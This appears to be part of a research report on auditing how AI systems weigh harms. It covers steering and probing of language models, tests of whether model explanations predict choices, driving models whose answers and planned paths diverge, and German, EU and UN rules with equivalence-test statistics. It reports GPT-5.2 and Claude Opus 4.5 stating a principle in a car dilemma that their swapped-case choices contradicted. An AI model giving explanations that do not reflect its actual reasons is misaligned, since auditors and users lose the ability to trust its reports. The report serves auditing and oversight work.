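To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers can change it and see whether the model's choices change. In *activation steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. The change was at most 6% of the average size of the activations, but the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

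The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate on that model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, may respond differently to steering at a single layer. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a quantity, but the effect on Gemma is strong evidence that something along the steered direction affects its choices.

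It is harder to establish what that something is. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested directions named after two ethical theories. Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. To get each direction, they subtracted a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply the theory. They then added the direction to the model's activations while it answered moral dilemmas, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each theory.

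Telling a model which theory to apply raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, a relative shift of 0.75 to 1 point. The two steering directions instead moved both scores together. In all three models tested, the directions' effects differed by less than 0.06 points, and at the larger dose up to a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. The directions mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical theory, and only 5 to 8% of their squared length distinguished one theory from the other. Directions built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did make the answers diverge, so the method can separate some concepts.

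An auditor of harms could easily make the mistake Xu and Sun describe. Suppose that adding a "pedestrian safety" direction makes a car brake earlier, and so does adding a "following driver's safety" direction. Both may just increase caution, in which case neither would be evidence of how the policy weighs one person against the other.

Other experiments measured moral choices more directly. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) estimated a direction from histories of moral conduct. Adding it made models choose the moral option more often, and subtracting it made them choose the self-serving one more often. The effect carried over to a different set of moral decisions in five or six of eight models, depending on the measure. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on 655 internal features in a game where the model divides money between itself and another player.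 The researchers measured how much the model gave away, then applied the same intervention to puzzles that require a number but involve no other person. An audit needs this kind of control because a direction that only makes a model write larger numbers would otherwise look like generosity.

None of these experiments changed the weight on one harm and measured how an exchange rate moved. In such an experiment, if a car with a rate of 5 to 1 starts braking at a pedestrian risk of 4%, doubling the weight on the pedestrian should make it start at 2%. Doubling the car's estimate of the risk would have the same effect, so the auditor would also have to show that the estimate stayed the same.

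A probe can't easily settle that second point. If the auditor trains it to predict the true risk, it may recover 8% from the activations while the rest of the network acts as though the risk were 3%. The direction it finds also isn't necessarily the only one, since Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that predicted the same preferences. Their probe for Qwen's default character failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, so an auditor would have to repeat the work after retraining.

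### What a model's explanations predict

For a language model, asking for an explanation is much cheaper than looking inside. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do in a slightly different case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanations removed, net of any new errors:

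gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors eliminated, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of this gain didn't depend on any special self-knowledge, because a plausible reason for an answer helps an observer whoever writes it. The gain was 30 to 36% when the predictors saw the model's own explanation, and 28 to 33% when they saw one by a different model that had given the same answer.

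The gain was smallest on the questions most like an audit of tradeoffs. It averaged 6% on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died in both versions, so the principle it had stated didn't explain its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

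One pair can't show that either model generally favours women, especially since each model answered each version only once. But it shows why an auditor should treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a model's explanation is that it avoids active measures, that implies an answer to the swapped dilemma, which the auditor can check. Between 6% and 15% of explanations from the models listed led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so reading explanations without checking them would sometimes leave an auditor worse off.

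### Answers and trajectories in driving

A vision-language-action model can explain its driving in words, but the explanation may have little to do with the path it plans. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests both in ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. It contains 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, such as what the car would do if a green light turned red. For 1,000 of the altered scenes, the researchers also constructed a reference path and compared it with the path the model planned.

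The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the 13 models did worse than guessing. The table gives results for seven of the driving models. Its last two columns show how often a model's path stayed essentially the same under the altered premise and how often it changed meaningfully in the right direction.

| Model | Correct answers | Average path error, original scene | Path unchanged | Path changed correctly |
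|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 42.9% | 10.2% |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 89.0% | 3.9% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 34.0% | 16.8% |

Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers was only weakly correlated with the path error in the original scenes (−0.1). WiseAD adapted its path correctly far more often than any other model, but it answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would. ImpromptuVLA had the most correct answers of the driving models but rarely adapted its path.

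With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether one model's answer and path agree in a particular scene. Chembu and colleagues have more direct evidence from a single scene, in which they replaced the models' written reasoning with text that recommended contradictory actions. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path every time, and so did OpenREAD as long as it was given the images.

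The altered premises appeared only in the text, while the camera images still showed the original scene. A model that keeps driving when the text says the light is red but the image shows green might still stop for a real red light. Gagvani and colleagues' planner did stop when they edited the light in the image. An auditor could combine the two methods by editing the image, asking the model for both an answer and a path for the same scene, and counting how often the answer and the path imply the same choice between harms.

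## Testing a policy against a legal limit on tradeoffs

Two assessors who weight values differently can disagree about whether a self-driving car passed a test. A legislature can settle part of that disagreement by limiting the weights, and an auditor can then test a policy against the limit. Germany and the European Union have set such limits for self-driving cars, but their rules are short and leave several decisions to whoever designs the test.

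### What German law forbids

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added by the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements (given in English in Kirchmair, 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*). The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it has to choose between harming different legally protected interests, such as a person and a parked car, it must put human life first. If every option endangers human life, it must not "provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

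The requirements draw on a 2017 report by a government ethics commission. The commission's ninth rule listed age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as forbidden grounds, but the act has no such list. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that this leaves unclear whether obeying traffic rules is a personal characteristic. If it is, a car may not steer towards a jaywalker to spare someone who waited for the light.

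A decree of June 2022 added a rule for cases where a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. The car must not put its occupants' protection above that of the other people. A Mercedes representative had earlier announced that the company's cars would put their owners' safety first.

### Does the act allow counting lives?

Suppose a car can't stop in time and must either continue towards five people or steer towards one. The act doesn't state whether the number of people in each path may affect the choice.

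Most German legal scholars think nobody may offset one life against others, because the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in a case about hijacked aircraft, holding that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act plausibly follows this view, but they want a clear statement from the legislature.

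The wording gives some support to the opposite reading. The legislature adopted the ban on personal characteristics from the commission's ninth rule, but not the rule's ban on offsetting victims. The size of a group isn't a characteristic of anyone in it, and the act's first requirement is to reduce harm. The commission was divided on the issue. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasoned that a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of its eventual victims, as long as nobody knows who they will be.

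Kirchmair argues that shooting down an aircraft kills particular people almost for certain, whereas a car usually chooses between probabilities of a collision. Road users who didn't know which group they would be in would therefore have reason to prefer cars that protect the larger one. Kirchmair concludes that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights probably neither requires nor forbids programming cars to do so.

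The argument depends on everyone's risk falling equally, which an auditor can check by adding up risk by group. If all six people in the example were equally likely to stand in any of the six places, steering towards the one would cut each person's chance of being hit from 5/6 to 1/6. But a cyclist usually rides alone, while a car may hold four people. A policy that always protected the larger group could raise cyclists' risk, and they would then have no reason to agree to it in advance. An auditor can report how the number of people at risk affects a policy's choices, but German law sets no clear threshold for an acceptable result.

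### The EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Its second annex contains close equivalents of the German rules. The driving system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. When a risk to life is unavoidable, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. It must not put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. It should also take road users' vulnerability into account when avoiding or mitigating a collision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these clauses unchanged.

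The ban on weighting and the rule about people outside the vehicle both appear under the heading of critical scenarios and emergency operation. The annex lists separate duties for ordinary driving, including keeping appropriate distances and giving priority to human life. A car that habitually passes too close to cyclists makes its tradeoff in ordinary driving, so the two more specific rules may not apply.

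One tradeoff in the regulation is specific enough to test directly. If another vehicle cuts in front of a bus with standing passengers, the bus has to avoid a collision only if braking at 2.4 metres per second squared would be enough. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the threshold is 6 metres per second squared. Harder braking is more likely to make standing passengers fall, so the regulation exposes them to more risk to protect a pedestrian or cyclist than to protect people in another vehicle. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the bus must avoid a vehicle that cuts in at least 3.63 seconds before they would collide. For a bus whose passengers all wear seat belts, the minimum is 1.64 seconds.

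Approval authorities may test any requirement in the second annex, but the regulation's minimum set of traffic scenarios doesn't include a choice between two people. Its general safety criterion, a suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, counts everyone on the road together, so a fleet could meet it even if every person killed was outside the vehicle.

### The UN rules of 2026

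On 24 June 2026, a UN forum established a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, now No. 26. China, the EU and the United States were among the parties that voted for it, according to *ADS* (2026), a page from the vehicle-regulation tracking service GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also approved a companion text, UN Regulation No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the global regulation is a template each country can choose to adopt, while the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it. No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

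Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety case and a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. After release, the manufacturer must monitor how the vehicles perform and report serious events.

Published accounts of the rules mention no requirement for evidence about tradeoffs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring that a system "shall not cause a collision" and, if it can't avoid one, "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley adds that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six subjects that the draft covers, and weighing harms is not one of them. These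 are summaries, so they could omit a relevant clause. But a duty to mitigate severity doesn't specify how to weigh an injury to a passenger against an injury to a cyclist.

A manufacturer could still include such evidence in its safety case, and the draft guidance on the rules gives it some reason to do so. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal that tests should capture a broad range of other road users' behaviours and characteristics. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of test participants with calculations. A separate proposal, on testing how a system hands over or stops when it can't continue, removed references to sample-size methods.

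### Proving that there is no difference

The usual significance test is poorly suited to confirming "no weighting by age", because it starts from the assumption that there is no difference and only measures evidence against it. Suppose a policy brakes for 50% of adults and 40% of children in otherwise identical scenes. With 100 runs for each group, the test would fail to detect this gap about 70% of the time. A developer could improve the chance of passing by doing fewer runs.

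An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first sets a tolerance, δ, for the difference in braking rates. The policy passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. This is the same as running two tests at 5% significance, one to rule out a gap of δ or more against children and one to rule out the same gap against adults.

If the policy brakes in a share p of runs for both groups, the number of independent runs needed per group is approximately

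n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 gives a policy with no true difference an 80% chance of passing. For a policy that brakes half the time:

| Tolerance | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 10,700 |
| 1 point | 43,000 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs needed, and no finite number of runs can prove a difference of exactly zero. If the true difference is half a percentage point, showing that it is below 1 point takes about 124,000 runs per group. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer. With 95 runs per group, an ordinary test would detect the difference between braking rates of 60% and 40% about four times in five.

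The two kinds of test can disagree, as these invented results show:

| Runs per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | Does an ordinary test find a difference? | Is the difference shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 points | −5.8 to 5.8 | No | No |
| 1,700 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

The braking rates in the first row are identical, but the number of runs is too small to rule out a gap of 5 points. In the last row the policy treats the groups differently, but the difference is within the tolerance.

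The runs have to be independent. A policy without randomness will act the same way in all 43,000 runs if the scene never changes, so the auditor has to draw different scenes from the conditions of interest. Simulation makes this many runs feasible. On a proving ground, the 86,000 runs for a 1-point tolerance would take about seven years of 40-hour weeks at ten minutes each.

Fewer scenes are needed if the auditor uses counterfactual pairs, in which each scene appears once with an adult and once with a child. If the policy acts differently in only 5% of pairs, about 4,300 pairs are enough for a 1-point tolerance. But an average can hide opposite differences, as when a policy brakes less for children at night and more by day, so the auditor should test each important condition separately. If a policy with no difference in any of ten conditions has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has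 only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many pairs per condition.

Neither the German act nor the EU regulation sets a tolerance. A regulator could derive one from the harm it permits. If failing to brake brings a 4% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 5-percentage-point gap in braking means 20 more collisions per 10,000 encounters, and a 1-point gap means 4. The regulator should choose the tolerance before seeing any results, because otherwise it can always pick one that the policy meets.

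### People inside and outside the car

The rule on passengers requires a different, one-sided test because a car may favour a pedestrian over its passenger but not the reverse. In a hypothetical scene, driving on gives the pedestrian a 10% chance of dying, and swerving gives the passenger the same chance. A policy that weights them equally and chooses at random between equal risks would protect the pedestrian in half of the runs. Showing that the true share is not below 45% would take about 620 independent runs.

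When the pedestrian and the passenger face equal risks, a slight preference for the centre of the lane could make the car drive on every time. The auditor should therefore also find the indifference point, by holding the passenger's risk from swerving at 10% and raising the pedestrian's risk until the car swerves. If the car swerves once the pedestrian's risk reaches 10.5%, the preference is trivial. If it drives on until the risk reaches 30%, it acts as though the passenger's life counted three times as much as the pedestrian's.

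### When a child moves differently from an adult

Age is harder to test because children run, turn and stop less predictably than adults. Suppose a policy brakes whenever someone has more than a 4% chance of stepping into the car's path. At the same spot on the kerb, a child has a 6% chance of doing so and an adult has a 3% chance. The policy brakes only for the child, although it gives both the same weight.

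A policy can also treat a child and an adult identically yet weight their safety differently. Suppose a second policy starts braking at the same distance from the kerb for both, when the child's risk of being hit is 6% and the adult's is 3%. If the drawbacks of braking are the same in both cases, the policy acts as though hitting the child were half as bad as hitting the adult. The auditor has to decide whether to compare the car's actions or the risks at which it takes them.

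The EU regulation doesn't treat all pedestrians the same either. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. This requirement applies regardless of age, but it doesn't cover a running child, who moves faster than 5 km/h. For automated parking, the regulation calls for special attention to children and prams. The 2026 amendment bases its parking tests on the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies that size.

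Three tests can help to separate movement from weighting:

1. The adult and the child each move as real people of their age do. This measures the risk that each bears.
2. Both follow the same path at the same speed, and the auditor matches their height as far as possible. If the difference disappears, movement or size explains it. If it remains, the policy may be predicting from the child's appearance that the child will run.
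3. Both are already in the road, one on each side, and the car can't avoid both. The auditor then swaps them. Predictions about who will step out no longer matter, so a preference that follows the child from one side to the other is much better evidence of a weighting.

The third test matches the situation that the German and EU bans describe. But a network that responds arbitrarily to such a rare scene may pass the equivalence test, and that result would show nothing about its ordinary driving.

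### Effects or reasons

Translations of the German act differ on the key verb. In Kirchmair's version, the system must not "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, which suggests a rule about design. In the version by Kriebitz and colleagues, it must not "factor in" such characteristics, which suggests a rule about how the system decides. Neither version clearly covers a network that leaves children at greater risk even though nobody designed it to weigh age.

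One argument for judging effects is that a child faces the same danger whether the cause is a weighting or a copied habit. Another is that behaviour alone can't establish a policy's reasons, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and an end-to-end system has no written rule to inspect. If the ban covered only deliberate design, almost any learned policy would comply, and developers would have an incentive not to look for differences. Kirchmair argues that regulating software requires numbers in the law, and it is much easier to set a number for an effect than for a reason.

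The ethics commission's concern behind the ban was human dignity, which supports judging a policy's reasons rather than its effects. A car that brakes later for a child because it saw the child later has not treated the child's life as worth less. A rule about effects could also prohibit sensible caution. If a car had to brake equally often for adults and children, its developer could comply by making it less careful around children. Unequal injury figures have many other causes, including where the cars drive and who walks there.

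The EU's vulnerability clause makes it harder to judge a policy by its reasons alone. An older pedestrian is more likely to die from the same impact, so a policy that minimises expected deaths would give that person more room. This could count as considering vulnerability, which the regulation encourages, or as weighting by age, which it forbids in an emergency. The German commission's list sharpens the conflict because it includes physical constitution. The conflict disappears if "vulnerability" only distinguishes pedestrians and cyclists from people in cars, but the regulation doesn't define the term.

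For a learned policy, the more workable approach is to start with its effects. The auditor would test whether the difference in risk exceeds the tolerance. If it does, the developer would have to show that the difference disappears when movement, size and visibility are the same. This puts the burden of proof on the party with access to the network and its training data, and still permits extra caution around a child who may run into the road.

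A car that treats two people differently only because it detects one of them poorly would pass such a test, since the difference disappears when it detects both equally well. But the car could still be unlawful. Under the European Commission's regulation, a system must detect pedestrians and respond appropriately to them, and the manufacturer must show that missed detections don't create an unreasonable risk. An auditor who finds that a car fails to detect children can report a breach of those duties without proving anything about how the car's policy trades off their lives.
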